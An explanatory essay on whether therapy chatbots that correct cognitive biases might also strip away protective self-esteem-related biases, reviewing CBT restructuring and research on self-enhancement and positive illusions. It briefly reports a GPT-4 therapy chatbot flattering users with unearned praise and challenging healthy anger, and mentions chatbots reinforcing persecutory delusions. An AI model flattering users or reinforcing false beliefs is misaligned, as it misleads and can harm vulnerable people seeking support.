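# Can Therapy Chatbots That Correct Cognitive Biases Also Remove Protective Ones?

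## The warning and the argument behind it

Companies and researchers offer therapeutic chatbots for mental health support. Most draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment in which people learn to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep their distress going. Developers of CBT-based chatbots generally want them to help users spot and correct biased thinking. Many people also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for support. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey from late 2025 in which 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults said they had used AI chatbots for mental health advice.

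Suppose an office manager who has just missed a deadline tells a therapy chatbot, "I ruin everything". A few messages earlier she wrote, "I am better at my job than most", although her appraisals put her near the middle of her team. The evidence supports neither belief; the first is biased against her and the second in her favour. A chatbot that corrected every biased belief would correct both. Most people would probably leave the flattering one alone, at least on the day of the missed deadline, but they would then need to explain why one false belief should be corrected and the other should not.

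In February 2025, a Polish research team, Rządeczka, Sterna and colleagues, published *The Efficacy of Conversational AI in Rectifying the Theory-of-Mind and Autonomy Biases* in JMIR Mental Health. They compared how well therapeutic and general-purpose chatbots recognise and correct six biases. In their conclusions, they write that some biases, such as those related to self-esteem, can help people therapeutically, and that minimising them "may cause more harmful biases to emerge".

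The warning takes up two sentences, and the authors cite nothing in support of it. The next sentence is about using chatbots to monitor people at risk of self-harm, and the paragraph's only reference supports a different claim, that chatbots could perpetuate delusions in people with schizophrenia. The study did not test the warning either. The researchers sent scripted messages to chatbots and graded the replies, so there was no user in whom one bias could shrink and another appear. The two sentences of the warning already appeared in the June 2024 preprint, Rządeczka, Sterna and colleagues' *The Efficacy of Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Rectifying the Theory of Mind* (2024), and the authors added no support for them in the eight months before publication.

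The authors also worry about the opposite in their introduction, which describes users who trust a chatbot too much and come to harm when "theoretically beneficial biases are unproportionally reinforced". The two worries are compatible if a helpful bias helps only in moderation, which is plausible, though the authors do not argue for it. They also list low self-esteem among the problems that biases can worsen. Biases related to self-esteem must then include some that lower it and some that support it, and the warning makes sense only for the second kind.

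The nearest thing to a source for the warning is an earlier paper by some of the same people, which they cite a few paragraphs before it when they ask for AI systems that respect biases as part of human cognition. In *Cognitive biases as an adaptive strategy in autism and schizophrenia spectrum*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and Moskalewicz (2023) argue that some biases in these conditions are strategies suited to particular environments. One of their examples roughly resembles the warning. They suggest that repetitive routines give autistic people a structure for time that would otherwise feel unpredictable. By that reasoning, a therapist who took the routine away would leave the person facing that unpredictability. But a routine is a behaviour, not a bias, and the argument as a whole is theoretical. Much of it concerns what may have been useful to early human societies rather than what helps people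 cope today.

In an interview for Science in Poland's *AI use in psychotherapy creates new opportunities, but also real risks*, Rządeczka talked about chatbots that reinforce false beliefs, for instance by telling someone with persecutory delusions to collect evidence for those delusions. He did not mention the loss of useful biases.

The warning is an aside without evidence, but it could still be right, and it bears on how researchers grade chatbots. Rządeczka and colleagues gave their highest mark to replies that equip the user to manage and correct a bias over the long term. One of the six biases they tested was the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence outcomes that do not depend on one's actions. Some psychologists count it among the positive illusions, unrealistically favourable beliefs that they think support mental health. Another test case was a user who blames her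 own failings on circumstances, a habit that presumably protects her self-esteem. A chatbot could therefore earn full marks for removing the kind of bias that Rządeczka and colleagues later defend.

### What cognitive restructuring corrects

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency for judgments to depart from what the evidence supports in one direction. The office manager has a bias if she nearly always overestimates how highly colleagues rate her, but not if her wrong guesses are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

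Clinicians more often speak of cognitive distortions, habitual errors of thought that feed distress. Susan Albers, a psychologist at the Cleveland Clinic, calls them "automatic, negative patterns of thinking that distort reality". The best-known examples go back to the psychiatrist Aaron Beck. According to Psychology Tools' *Cognitive Distortion / Cognitive Bias*, his 1963 work described arbitrary inference (drawing a conclusion without evidence for it), over-generalisation and dichotomous, or all-or-nothing, thinking. "I ruin everything" is an over-generalisation. "I am better at my job than most" is a cognitive bias if the speaker habitually judges herself that way against the evidence, but it is not a distortion in Albers's sense because it isn't negative. A designer would therefore try to correct it only if the aim was to correct biases rather than distortions.

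The usual method is cognitive restructuring, the CBT technique in which a person examines a distressing thought and replaces it with a more accurate or useful one. *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into exploration, evaluation and substitution. With the office manager, it might go like this.

The exploration step begins with an open question about what has been on her mind. She describes the missed deadline and the thought that came with it, "I ruin everything." In the evaluation step, the chatbot asks for concrete evidence for the thought, then for evidence against it. She offers the deadline and a quarrel with her sister as support, then remembers four reports she delivered on time this year and a friend who keeps coming to her for help. In the substitution step, the chatbot asks her to restate the thought using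 facts instead of assumptions, and she settles on "I missed a deadline that mattered, and I usually meet them." Therapists call this joint weighing of evidence collaborative empiricism. One of the mental health professionals who reviewed conversations for Wang and colleagues remarked that it works better when clients come up with the counter-evidence themselves.

The same procedure could work on the other belief, "I am better at my job than most". She could cite a client's praise as evidence for it and her appraisals as evidence against it, and she would end with "I am about as good at my job as my colleagues are". That thought is more accurate, but it is less clear that it is better for her. Wang and colleagues describe the aim of restructuring as "more accurate or beneficial perspectives". With "I ruin everything", the accurate thought is also the one that hurts less, so there is no need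 to choose between the two aims. With the flattering belief, the more accurate thought may not be the more beneficial one. The problem probably arises less often in ordinary therapy, because restructuring starts from a thought that troubles the person, and this one does not trouble her.

### Scripted and generated replies

Whether a chatbot would question the flattering belief depends partly on how it produces its replies. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines rule-based chatbots as programs that follow set rules, decision trees or fixed options. Such a program matches the user's words to a keyword or an intention its designers anticipated, then returns the reply they attached to it. Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA worked this way. In an example from *Use of Generic Large Language Model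 Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a user who mentions issues with "my mother" gets the reply "tell me more about your mother".

A chatbot built on a large language model writes each reply afresh instead of drawing on such a stock. It uses patterns of language that the model learned from very large amounts of text, and it bases the reply on the user's message, the conversation so far and the developer's instructions.

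The difference could be considerable for the office manager. The designers of a rule-based chatbot may well have included a rule that responds to words like "everything" and "never". They are much less likely to have written one for mild boasting, so the chatbot would leave her good opinion of her work alone, though probably not because they meant to protect it. The developer of a language-model chatbot describes the task in general terms instead of listing the thoughts to challenge, so the model's training largely determines which ones it challenges.

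Wang and colleagues instructed OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to act as a cognitive behavioural therapist, gave it ten example dialogues and had 19 people use it. The professionals who read the conversations agreed that it followed the steps of restructuring. But one of them noticed that it challenged anger that was a healthy reaction to another person's behaviour, and answered "That's a great example!" to users who had hardly given one.

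Therapy chatbots have been moving towards generated replies. When Rządeczka and colleagues ran their tests, the chatbot Wysa was mainly rule-based, while its competitor Youper already seemed to include some generative AI. Golden and Aboujaoude report that Wysa now combines generative AI with a fixed framework. They also report that Woebot, which many regard as the first therapy chatbot and which seems to have kept to scripted replies, closed in 2025. Rządeczka and colleagues expect language models to make therapeutic chatbots better at correcting biases. If their warning is sound, this would also make the chatbots riskier, because they could presumably talk people out of helpful biases as well as harmful ones.

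Trials of these products provide little evidence about this either way. Du and colleagues pooled 15 studies and found that rule-based chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by about 0.27 standard deviations more than the comparison conditions, a small effect (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51). The estimate for chatbots with language models was higher, at 0.41, but its interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, which is compatible with a large benefit or with harm. These results are based on symptom scores, and a person's depression can lift while her biases stay the same or change in ways that no one measured.

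### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises.

1. Some biases protect mental health.
2. Chatbots that reduce bias also reduce these protective biases.
3. Harmful biases then gain influence.
4. Designers can tell protective biases from harmful ones well enough to treat them differently.

Rządeczka and colleagues state or imply all of this except the last item. A designer needs that item to act on the warning without giving up on correction altogether.

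A bias is protective, as I use the term here, if removing it and changing nothing else would leave the person worse off. The fact that contented people tend to flatter themselves doesn't establish this. Contentment may make people judge themselves generously, which would make the bias a by-product. Or the office manager may benefit from her confidence but not from its inaccuracy, so an equally confident colleague whose appraisals justified that confidence would do just as well. If explanations like these covered every case, no bias would be protective and the argument would fail. Evidence that people do worse after a favourable bias shrinks would be much stronger than a correlation between bias and wellbeing.

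The claim about chatbots could fail because they may not change anyone's biases. Users may ignore even a reply that experts rate highly. The claim could also fail if chatbots changed beliefs selectively, and there is some reason to expect this. Wang and colleagues suspect that their chatbot challenged healthy anger because its design favoured finding and correcting negative feelings. A chatbot designed that way would challenge "I ruin everything" but not the boast. A sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that flatters its users, might even inflate the boast.

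"Emerge", the verb in the original warning, could mean that a harmful bias gains influence because the bias opposing it is gone, or because it grows stronger itself. Suppose the office manager is thinking of applying for a promotion. Her belief that she ruins everything discourages her, her belief that she is better than most encourages her, and on balance she applies. If a chatbot corrects only the flattering belief, she may not apply, even though her self-criticism is no stronger than before. The premise would be false if protective biases were not holding harmful ones back, or if correcting one bias tended to weaken the others too. That might happen when someone who has learned to check one belief against the evidence starts checking the rest. Even then, if she relied on her good opinion of her work to get through the week, losing it would hurt her even if no other bias emerged.

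In practice, a designer could not tell protective biases from harmful ones if the same bias helped one person and harmed another in ways nobody could predict, or helped for a month and harmed over a year. The designer would then have to choose between correcting both kinds and correcting neither. Chatbots also tend to take what users write at face value, as Rządeczka and colleagues point out, and cannot easily detect what users leave out. Unless the office manager mentions her appraisals, the chatbot cannot determine whether "I am better at my job than most" is a bias or simply true.

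## Why self-esteem is not itself a bias

If the office manager's appraisals had been excellent, her belief that she is better at her job than most would be true. She would presumably have the same self-esteem as she does now, but no bias for a chatbot to correct.

The warning is about biases "related to self-esteem", a loose phrase that can cover several things. In *Does High Self-Esteem Cause Better Performance, Interpersonal Success, Happiness, or Healthier Lifestyles?*, Baumeister, Campbell and colleagues (2003) define self-esteem as how much value people place on themselves, and stress that this judgment need not be accurate. People with high self-esteem may be judging their abilities fairly or may simply be conceited, and those with low self-esteem may have a sound or distorted view of their shortcomings.

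Researchers nearly always measure self-esteem by asking people about it, most often with the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale of 1965. In *Is High Self-Esteem Beneficial?*, Orth and Robins (2022) give two of its items as examples, "On the whole, I am satisfied with myself" and a claim to be as capable as most people. The first expresses an attitude, and it is hard to see what evidence could refute it. The second is a comparison and could be false, but a person who agrees with it gets the same score whether or not it is true. Baumeister and colleagues point out that a test can show people they are wrong about their intelligence, but nobody has grounds for telling them that they have more or less self-esteem than they think. A bias is a departure from what the evidence supports, so self-esteem as a whole can't be one, although many of the beliefs that support it can be.

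Self-enhancement, by contrast, is a bias by definition, because it means viewing oneself more favourably than the evidence supports. Self-serving attribution is the habit of crediting oneself for successes and blaming circumstances for failures. Narcissism is a personality trait that Orth and Robins characterise by feelings of superiority, grandiosity and entitlement. They put its correlation with self-esteem at about .30 to .40, low enough that many people could think well of themselves without being narcissists. Narcissists with low self-esteem are much rarer, according to Baumeister and colleagues.

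### Four colleagues

Suppose four people in the same office all care a great deal about doing their jobs well. Each rates their own work out of ten, and their appraisals use the same scale and are fair.

| | Own rating | Appraisal | Self-esteem | Effect of an accurate correction on self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 8 | 8 | High | None |
| Oliver | 8 | 4 | High | Probably lowers it |
| Petra | 3 | 3 | Low | None |
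| Leo | 3 | 7 | Low | Probably raises it |

If a chatbot asked for evidence, Nadia would supply it and keep her opinion of herself, but Oliver would have to give his up. How far his self-esteem would fall depends on how much of it rests on his work. Baumeister and colleagues note that many people consider mathematical ability irrelevant to their overall worth, so they can be bad at it and still think well of themselves. Oliver may lose little self-esteem if he also takes pride in being a good father and is one.

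Petra has no bias about her work, and a chatbot that told her she was better at it than she thinks would give her one. She may still have a distorted belief if she concludes from "I am bad at this job" that "I am worthless", and cognitive restructuring could help her question that inference. Training or a different job would probably do more to help with her poor performance.

Cognitive therapists developed restructuring for clients like Leo. His view of his work is unfairly harsh, and correcting it should raise his self-esteem. If a designer told the chatbot not to correct any bias related to self-esteem, Leo would keep a false and painful belief.

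The office manager resembles Oliver when she boasts and Leo when she says she ruins everything. A designer therefore can't sort users into these four types and treat each type differently, because one user may need different treatment for different beliefs.

### Measuring self-enhancement

Researchers rarely have fair appraisals to check self-ratings against, so one method is to ask people how they compare with the average person. *Seeing the self through rose-colored glasses* notes that most people rate themselves above average in areas such as intelligence and driving ability. They cannot all be right, at least if "average" means the middle of the group. But the method doesn't identify who is wrong, because some people, such as Nadia, really are above average.

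Self-ratings can also be checked against observers' ratings or test scores. Baumeister and colleagues describe a study in which researchers photographed people and asked judges to rate their looks. Self-esteem correlated .59 with how attractive people thought they were, but .00 with the judges' ratings when the researchers took away flattering clothes and jewellery. In another study they review, people with higher self-esteem rated their own intelligence higher (a correlation of .35) but did not score significantly higher on an IQ test (−.07). In both studies, self-esteem was associated with favourable self-ratings but was almost no guide to whether people deserved them.

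All these standards have weaknesses. Observers have biases of their own, and there is no test for being a good friend. Some researchers use a personality questionnaire instead of making a comparison. In the meta-analysis *Self-enhancement and physical health*, 62% of the studies had measured social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Its correlation with health was .03. In the few studies where people compared themselves with others, the correlation was .18. The reported effect of "self-enhancement" may therefore depend on which of these the researchers measured.

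Even with a good standard, it is a mistake to simply subtract the appraisal or test score from the self-rating and check whether people with larger differences are happier. Oliver's difference is 4 and Leo's is −4. Nadia and Petra both have a difference of 0, even though only one of them thinks highly of herself.

Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018) explain why this matters in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test of Self-Enhancement*. Suppose happiness depends only on how people rate themselves and is always twice the self-rating. Nadia and Oliver then score 16, and Petra and Leo score 6. Across the four of them, the difference score correlates .71 with happiness, even though Oliver is exactly as happy as Nadia, who doesn't overrate herself. The correlation arises because the difference score rises with the self-rating. A researcher could mistake it for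 evidence that overrating oneself makes people happy, when the benefit comes only from the favourable self-view.

Their remedy is to keep the two numbers apart in a regression:

*H* = β₀ + β₁*S* + β₂*T* + *e*

Here *H* is happiness, *S* is the self-rating, *T* is the appraisal or test score, and *e* is whatever the other terms don't explain. Self-enhancement goes with happiness only if β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative. A positive β₁ means that among equally able people, those who rate themselves higher are happier. A negative β₂ means that among people who rate themselves equally, the less able are happier, so Oliver would have to be happier than Nadia. In the example, β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 0, so the second condition fails.

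*Enhanced versus simply positive* (2018), by the same team, applied the test to three studies of how people rate their own intellect, with 566 participants in all. Many apparent effects of self-enhancement turned out to be effects of a positive self-view alone. *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?* (Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, 2019) analyzed a larger sample of 2,823 people and again found that a positive self-view was the best predictor of most measures of adjustment, though a few specific effects of self-enhancement remained.

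If that is right, Oliver gains nothing from the error itself, but he could still lose from having it corrected. Whether his bias counts as protective depends on what stays the same when it is removed. If his work improved to match his confidence, he would be in Nadia's position and lose nothing, but if his work stayed the same, he would lose the confidence. A chatbot can't improve his appraisal, at least in the short run, so it can close the gap only by lowering his self-rating. However, these studies compared different people and did not follow anyone whose self-rating a therapist had lowered.

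### Credit and blame

Oliver may have kept his high opinion of his work by explaining away his bad results. Most people seem to do this to some degree. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, pooled 266 studies of how people explain good and bad events. On average, people attributed good events more than bad ones to internal, lasting and wide-ranging causes, such as talent. The difference was large, at 0.96 standard deviations. It was 1.28 in samples without mental disorders, 0.46 in samples with anxiety and only 0.21 in samples with depression.

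These figures could mean that the habit protects people from depression, or equally that depression weakens the habit. Asian samples averaged 0.30, not much more than depressed samples, so a weak self-serving tendency is not in itself a sign of illness. The measure also captures an asymmetry in how people explain their successes and failures, which is not necessarily an error. Someone who usually succeeds through skill and fails through bad luck would show the asymmetry even if all their explanations were correct.

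*Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs* (Mayer, Schröder and colleagues, 2026) suggests how such explanations could sustain a self-view. The researchers asked 64 students to estimate quantities such as the height of houses and the weight of animals. Before each estimate, the students predicted how they would do compared with a reference group. Afterwards they saw a made-up result, such as having beaten 94% of the group. The researchers chose the results so that each student appeared to do mostly well in two categories and mostly badly in the other two. In one good and one bad category, they also warned the student that the computer might have altered the result, and asked each time whether the student thought it had.

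The team then modelled how the predictions changed. In simplified form, the next prediction equals the current one plus a fraction of the gap between the result and the current prediction. The fraction was typically about 0.24 when the result was worse than predicted and 0.11 when it was better. When students blamed the computer, they adjusted by only about half as much.

If a student expects to beat 50% of the group and learns that she beat 30%, the surprise is −20 points, and she lowers her prediction by about 5 points. If she thinks the computer tampered with the result, she lowers it by a little over 2 points. A pleasant surprise of the same size would have raised it by about 2 points.

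Students blamed the computer more often after disappointing results than after pleasing ones, though it had behaved the same way in both cases. This self-serving pattern was stronger in students with higher self-esteem, but the link was only just significant and the sample of 64 was small. Mayer and colleagues found no significant link between the pattern and depressive symptoms, which fits poorly with the low figure for depression in the meta-analysis. They suggest that too few of their students were depressed enough for a link to show, or that the pattern has more to do with low self-esteem than with depression.

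Two biases worked against each other in the same task. The students gave too much weight to bad news, then discounted some of it by blaming the computer. A student who stopped blaming the computer would presumably take the bad news at full weight, which is close to what Rządeczka and colleagues warned about. But Mayer and colleagues did not train anyone out of the habit, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot did.

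### What high self-esteem is good for

A fall in Oliver's self-esteem would matter most if self-esteem does people some good. In 1986 California agreed to fund a task force on self-esteem, and the assemblyman behind it hoped at one point that raising self-esteem would help balance the state's budget. Baumeister and colleagues reviewed the research in 2003 and concluded that high self-esteem brings pleasant feelings and more initiative, including persistence after failure, but little else. They wrote that it was "not a major predictor or cause of almost anything", with the possible exception of happiness. They distrusted studies in which people rated their own outcomes, since someone who speaks well of himself on one questionnaire will probably do so on the next. Baumeister and Vohs (2018) recalled that all four authors had changed their views while writing the review.

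Orth and Robins came to a more favourable conclusion in 2022, mainly from studies that followed people over time. These studies compare people who start with the same level of, for example, depression to see whether those with higher self-esteem do better later. The effects were small but fairly consistent, at .08 for both relationship quality and school achievement and .09 for job satisfaction. The largest was for depression, at −.16 across 77 studies and 35,501 people. Of two people who are equally depressed at the start, the one with self-esteem a standard deviation higher will on average be 0.16 standard deviations less depressed later.

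Krueger, Baumeister and Vohs (2022), in *Feeling good without doing good*, objected that the benefits for objective outcomes depend on the outcome and the area of life. Orth and Robins (2022), in *The Benefits of Self-Esteem*, replied with objective results from every area they had reviewed, such as school dropout, criminal convictions and prescriptions for antidepressants. They also argued that a habit of answering too positively would already have affected people's earlier answers, which the analyses take into account. This is a good reply, though the habit could still affect the results somewhat if the earlier answers captured it imperfectly.

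The two sides disagree least about happiness and depression, the outcomes that matter most here. Even Baumeister and colleagues were persuaded that high self-esteem leads to greater happiness, and thought that low self-esteem makes depression more likely in some circumstances. Neither side has proved causation. Programmes that raise self-esteem seem to reduce depression and anxiety, but Orth and Robins admit that these programmes may also change other things, such as optimism.

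If the link with depression is causal, the average harm from a correction would probably be modest, though some users would be harmed more. If a chatbot lowered Oliver's self-esteem by half a standard deviation, the estimate of −.16 implies that he would end up about 0.08 standard deviations more depressed. The average benefit that Du and colleagues found for rule-based chatbots was more than three times as large.

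Almost none of this evidence separates Oliver from Nadia, because self-esteem questionnaires don't measure whether people deserve their good opinion of themselves. Six longitudinal studies cited by Orth and Robins come closest, because they also measured narcissism. Self-esteem still predicted less depression after the researchers controlled for narcissism, while narcissism predicted essentially nothing after they controlled for self-esteem. This is evidence against the idea that grandiosity protects people, but Oliver only overrates his work, which he could do without being grandiose.

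The original warning is therefore too broad. A chatbot that corrects biases accurately puts self-esteem at risk only when a person's self-esteem rests on a false belief. Even then, the person may not lose much self-esteem if true beliefs can support it instead.

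## Whether positive illusions protect mental health

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists would have counted Oliver's inflated view of his work against his mental health. Marie Jahoda surveyed theories of mental health in 1958 and found that most considered contact with reality critical, meaning that a healthy person sees things as they are, even when they wish those things were different.

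Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, would have agreed with Oliver. They thought clinicians had come to see accuracy as a mark of health because some of their patients were badly out of touch with reality, and so had overlooked smaller distortions in people who were well. Social psychologists, who mostly ran experiments on people without disorders, kept finding such distortions, most of them flattering. If these flattering beliefs protect mental health, the warning's first premise, that some biases are protective, is true.

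### Three illusions

Taylor and Brown grouped the distortions into three positive illusions. The most familiar is an unrealistically favourable view of oneself. People remember their successes better than their failures, regard their talents as rare and their weaknesses as common, and believe they have improved at things that matter to them even when their performance has stayed the same. In one study, observers watched students do a group task and rated how friendly, warm and assertive each student was. The students gave themselves higher ratings than the observers did.

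People also exaggerate their control over events. They tend to think they have more influence over dice when they throw the dice themselves. And they are unrealistically optimistic. Most people think they are more likely than their peers to earn a good salary or have a gifted child, and less likely to have a car accident or fall ill, which can't be true of all of them.

An illusion can be common without being useful, so Taylor and Brown looked separately for evidence that illusions help. They took criteria of mental health from the clinical literature but left out accurate self-perception, because including it would have made illusions unhealthy by definition. The main remaining criteria were happiness and the ability to care for others and do productive work.

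They cited surveys in which people with high self-esteem, a sense of control and hopes for the future were more likely to say they were happy. The evidence about caring for others was largely indirect. People in a good mood help others more and start more conversations, so an illusion might make people kinder by cheering them up. At work, confident people try harder and persist longer, so overestimating their ability can make the estimate partly true. Oliver might take on a difficult client whom a more realistic colleague would turn down, and sometimes succeed.

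Much of this evidence is about favourable beliefs, whether or not they are illusions, so it doesn't separate Oliver from Nadia.

Research on illness provides more direct evidence of positive illusions. Taylor had earlier studied patients with breast cancer, many of whom believed they could personally keep the cancer from coming back, even when a recurrence was likely. Those who believed this were better adjusted. Taylor and Brown therefore expected illusions to be most useful in adversity.

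They also had to explain how people keep these beliefs despite evidence against them. They attributed this partly to tact, since friends and colleagues seldom give negative feedback and soften it when they do. People also tend to read ambiguous feedback as favourable. After clearly negative feedback, their opinion of themselves may fall for a while and then recover. A chatbot that asked the office manager for evidence against her boast would do something her friends avoid. But if her opinion of her work soon recovered, the correction would do her little good or harm.

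Taylor and Brown concluded that the capacity for positive illusions is "a valuable human resource to be nurtured and promoted" rather than a fault to correct. Their conclusion anticipated Rządeczka and colleagues' warning by more than three decades. However, Taylor and Brown admitted that most of the evidence was correlational and that the experiments were too short to reveal long-term harm.

### The dispute with Colvin and Block

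Colvin and Block (1994) argued in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health?* that nobody had convincingly linked illusions to mental health. They also questioned whether the beliefs were illusions at all. People define good qualities in different ways and choose comparisons that suit them. If an office manager thinks being good at her job means being patient with clients, and a colleague thinks it means working fast, each could be better than most by their own standard. Students at elite universities, who made up many of the samples, may also be right to think they are better than average.

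Taylor and Brown (1994) replied in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* that students also rate themselves above other students at the same university, and that patients rate themselves above others with the same disease, which answers the point about elite students. They answered the point about definitions by saying that choosing a flattering standard is one way people create illusions. That is less convincing, at least for a chatbot. If the office manager means that she is unusually patient with clients, and she is, a chatbot that tried to correct her would introduce an error.

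Much of the exchange was about whether depressed people see themselves accurately. Taylor and Brown conceded that the evidence was mixed, but said their theory did not depend on it because the theory was about healthy people.

Colvin and Block also objected to building a theory of mental health on laboratory experiments with students. Taylor and Brown agreed that such experiments were not enough, and cited research on people with serious illnesses. In one study, men who had tested positive for HIV were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than men who knew they had tested negative, which suggests that some of this optimism was unrealistic. Yet the more optimistic men were less fatalistic and did more to look after their health, whereas one would expect false optimism to make people careless. This is a correlation, though, and men who were looking after their health had some reason to be optimistic.

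The exchange ended without agreement. In a one-page rejoinder, *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, Block and Colvin (1994) wrote that the two interpretations "cannot be reconciled" and told readers to make up their own minds.

A year later, Colvin, Block and Funder (1995) published three studies, two of them longitudinal, in *Overly Positive Self-Evaluations and Personality*. They classed people as self-enhancers if they described themselves more favourably than trained examiners or friends did. Independent judges considered the self-enhancers poorly adjusted.

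In *Portrait of the Self-Enhancer* (2003), Taylor, Lerner and colleagues used both sides' methods on the same people. They recruited 92 people at a university in Los Angeles, nearly all of them students, and had them compare themselves with their peers on 21 good qualities and 21 bad ones. These comparisons and two other questionnaires gave each person a self-enhancement score. The participants also filled in scales of mental health and distress, gave an interview about their relationships, work and stress, and wrote down their earliest memories. Two judges who did not know the scores watched the interviews and rated how mentally healthy each person seemed. The same judges and an experienced clinician rated the memories. For 55 participants, a friend also provided ratings.

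Participants who self-enhanced more reported much better mental health (a standardised coefficient of .68) and less distress (−.50). The interview ratings showed a much weaker relationship in the same direction (.23). The ratings of early memories showed no simple relationship with self-enhancement, but the clinician had complained that he was given too little information, so this result is probably weak evidence.

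The researchers excluded anyone in treatment for a mental health problem so that a few distressed people wouldn't produce the result. This was a sensible precaution, but it left out many of the people who might use a therapy chatbot.

### Self-ratings on both sides

Some people may give favourable answers about everything, which would explain the fall from .68 to .23. That possibility is why Baumeister and colleagues distrusted studies in which people rated their own outcomes.

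The largest attempt to deal with this is *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 299 samples with 126,916 people. It defined personal adjustment as life satisfaction, good moods, few bad moods and little depression.

| How researchers measured personal adjustment | Link with self-enhancement | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | .18 | 237 | 117,141 |
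| Self-ratings, with a test or observers as a check on self-enhancement | .20 | 25 | 5,589 |
| Ratings by other people | .12 | 29 | 4,760 |
| Ratings by mental health experts only | .25 | 6 | 681 |
| Later adjustment, allowing for earlier adjustment | .14 | 10 | 1,432 |

These links are small. A correlation of .18 means that differences in self-enhancement account for about 3% of the differences in adjustment. The link is weaker but still present when other people rate the adjustment, so people's tendency to describe themselves favourably can't easily explain all of it. The link was also no stronger among people in adverse circumstances (.16), where Taylor and Brown had expected illusions to help most.

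Dufner and colleagues found a negative link between self-enhancement and adjustment in only one group of studies, and they attributed it to a flaw in the method. Suppose a woman and a man both rate their own leadership at 7. The woman's friend thinks highly of her and gives her 7 for leadership and 7 for happiness. The man's friend is less impressed and gives him 4 for both. If a researcher subtracts the friend's leadership rating from the self-rating, the woman scores 0 for self-enhancement and the man scores 3. He looks like an unhappy self-enhancer, but the two cases differ only in what the friends think. The three studies that used this method had an average correlation of −.17. Colvin, Block and Funder's results may have the same weakness, since they also relied on observers both to provide the benchmark for self-ratings and to judge adjustment.

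The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack is much more sceptical of the positive results. On his blog, Replication Index, he argues that the evidence for the theory is "itself illusory" because it compares self-ratings with self-ratings. He also reviewed the studies in which other people rated the participants' adjustment. Many of these measured self-enhancement with social desirability scales, which partly pick up real differences in personality. In some others, the raters had only just met the participants. In one such study, the correlation between self-enhancement and rated adjustment was .36 at first, but −.11 when the raters judged the same people again later.

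Schimmack is less fair to the 2003 study. He writes that it showed no significant correlation between self-enhancement and peers' ratings of mental health. That is true of the ratings based on early memories, but self-enhancement did correlate with the ratings based on interviews (.21).

Schimmack tested this himself, with Hyunji Kim, in 458 families, each consisting of a student and both parents. They measured positive illusions by people's tendency to rate themselves favourably across personality traits, and well-being by what all three family members agreed on. They found no significant relationship between the two, but the same illusions were much more strongly related to people's own ratings of their well-being. Self-ratings could exaggerate the benefit or even create the appearance of one, while relying on family agreement could underestimate it, because parents may well miss some of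 what their children feel. In a later post, *How to Build a Monster Model of Well-Being* (Replication Index, 2021), Schimmack concludes from the few studies of this kind that any effect is "at best small", which is not far from the .12 in the meta-analysis.

The social benefits of self-enhancement are less clear. Dufner and colleagues found that strangers liked self-enhancers slightly more than they liked others (.11), but people who already knew them did not (−.04, too small to distinguish from zero). A new client might therefore accept Oliver's view of himself more readily than his longtime colleagues do. The effect also depended on which traits people overrated. Those who exaggerated their competence or assertiveness struck others as more assertive and dominant (.21) but less warm and trustworthy (−.10).

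### A favourable view or an inflated one

Even if the small link with adjustment is real, it could come entirely from how favourable people's self-views are, rather than from how inflated they are. Dufner and colleagues' evidence that inflation matters is weaker than it looks. They relied on the link being just as strong (.20) in the studies that checked people's self-ratings against a test or observers.

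They recommend predicting each person's self-rating from the appraisal or test score and counting the remainder as self-enhancement. Among the four colleagues, an appraisal of 8 predicts a self-rating of about 6.2. Nadia rates herself 8, so her self-enhancement score is 1.8, although she is exactly right about her work. Petra is also right, but she scores −1.8, as if she underrated herself. If happiness depended only on self-ratings, this measure would correlate .97 with happiness across the four colleagues, compared with .71 for the simple difference score, so it would mislead a researcher even more.

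Something similar probably happened in the 2003 study. Taylor and colleagues measured self-enhancement against friends' ratings, but this measure correlated .94 with participants' comparisons of themselves with their peers, so it contained little information about whether the participants were wrong.

Humberg et al. (2019) designed a study to separate these possibilities. They compared people's ratings of their own reasoning ability and vocabulary with their test results, and tested six hypotheses against one another on six measures of adjustment. The hypotheses lead to different predictions about the four colleagues if the appraisals stand in for test results.

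| Hypothesis | Best adjusted | Worst adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| A favourable self-view helps | Nadia and Oliver | Petra and Leo |
| A favourable self-view harms | Petra and Leo | Nadia and Oliver |
| Overrating oneself helps | Oliver | Leo |
| Overrating oneself harms | Leo | Oliver |
| Accuracy helps | Nadia and Petra | Oliver and Leo |
| Overrating oneself slightly helps | Nadia and Petra, though someone a point too high would do better still | Leo |

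A regression with only the self-rating *S* and the test score *T* can't represent the last two hypotheses, because they say that adjustment peaks at a certain gap between the two and falls off on either side. In the simplest version,

*H* = β₀ − *c*(*S* − *T* − *m*)²

where *H* is adjustment, *c* is a positive number that sets how quickly it falls off, and *m* is the best amount by which to overrate oneself. If accuracy is best, *m* is 0. If a slight illusion is best, *m* is a small positive number. Multiplying out the bracket produces *S*², *T*² and the product of *S* and *T*, so Humberg and colleagues used a model that includes these terms. They then compared how well the different hypotheses accounted for the data.

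The evidence best supported the first hypothesis on all but a few measures, and was generally against the last two. Greater accuracy alone would therefore not help Oliver.

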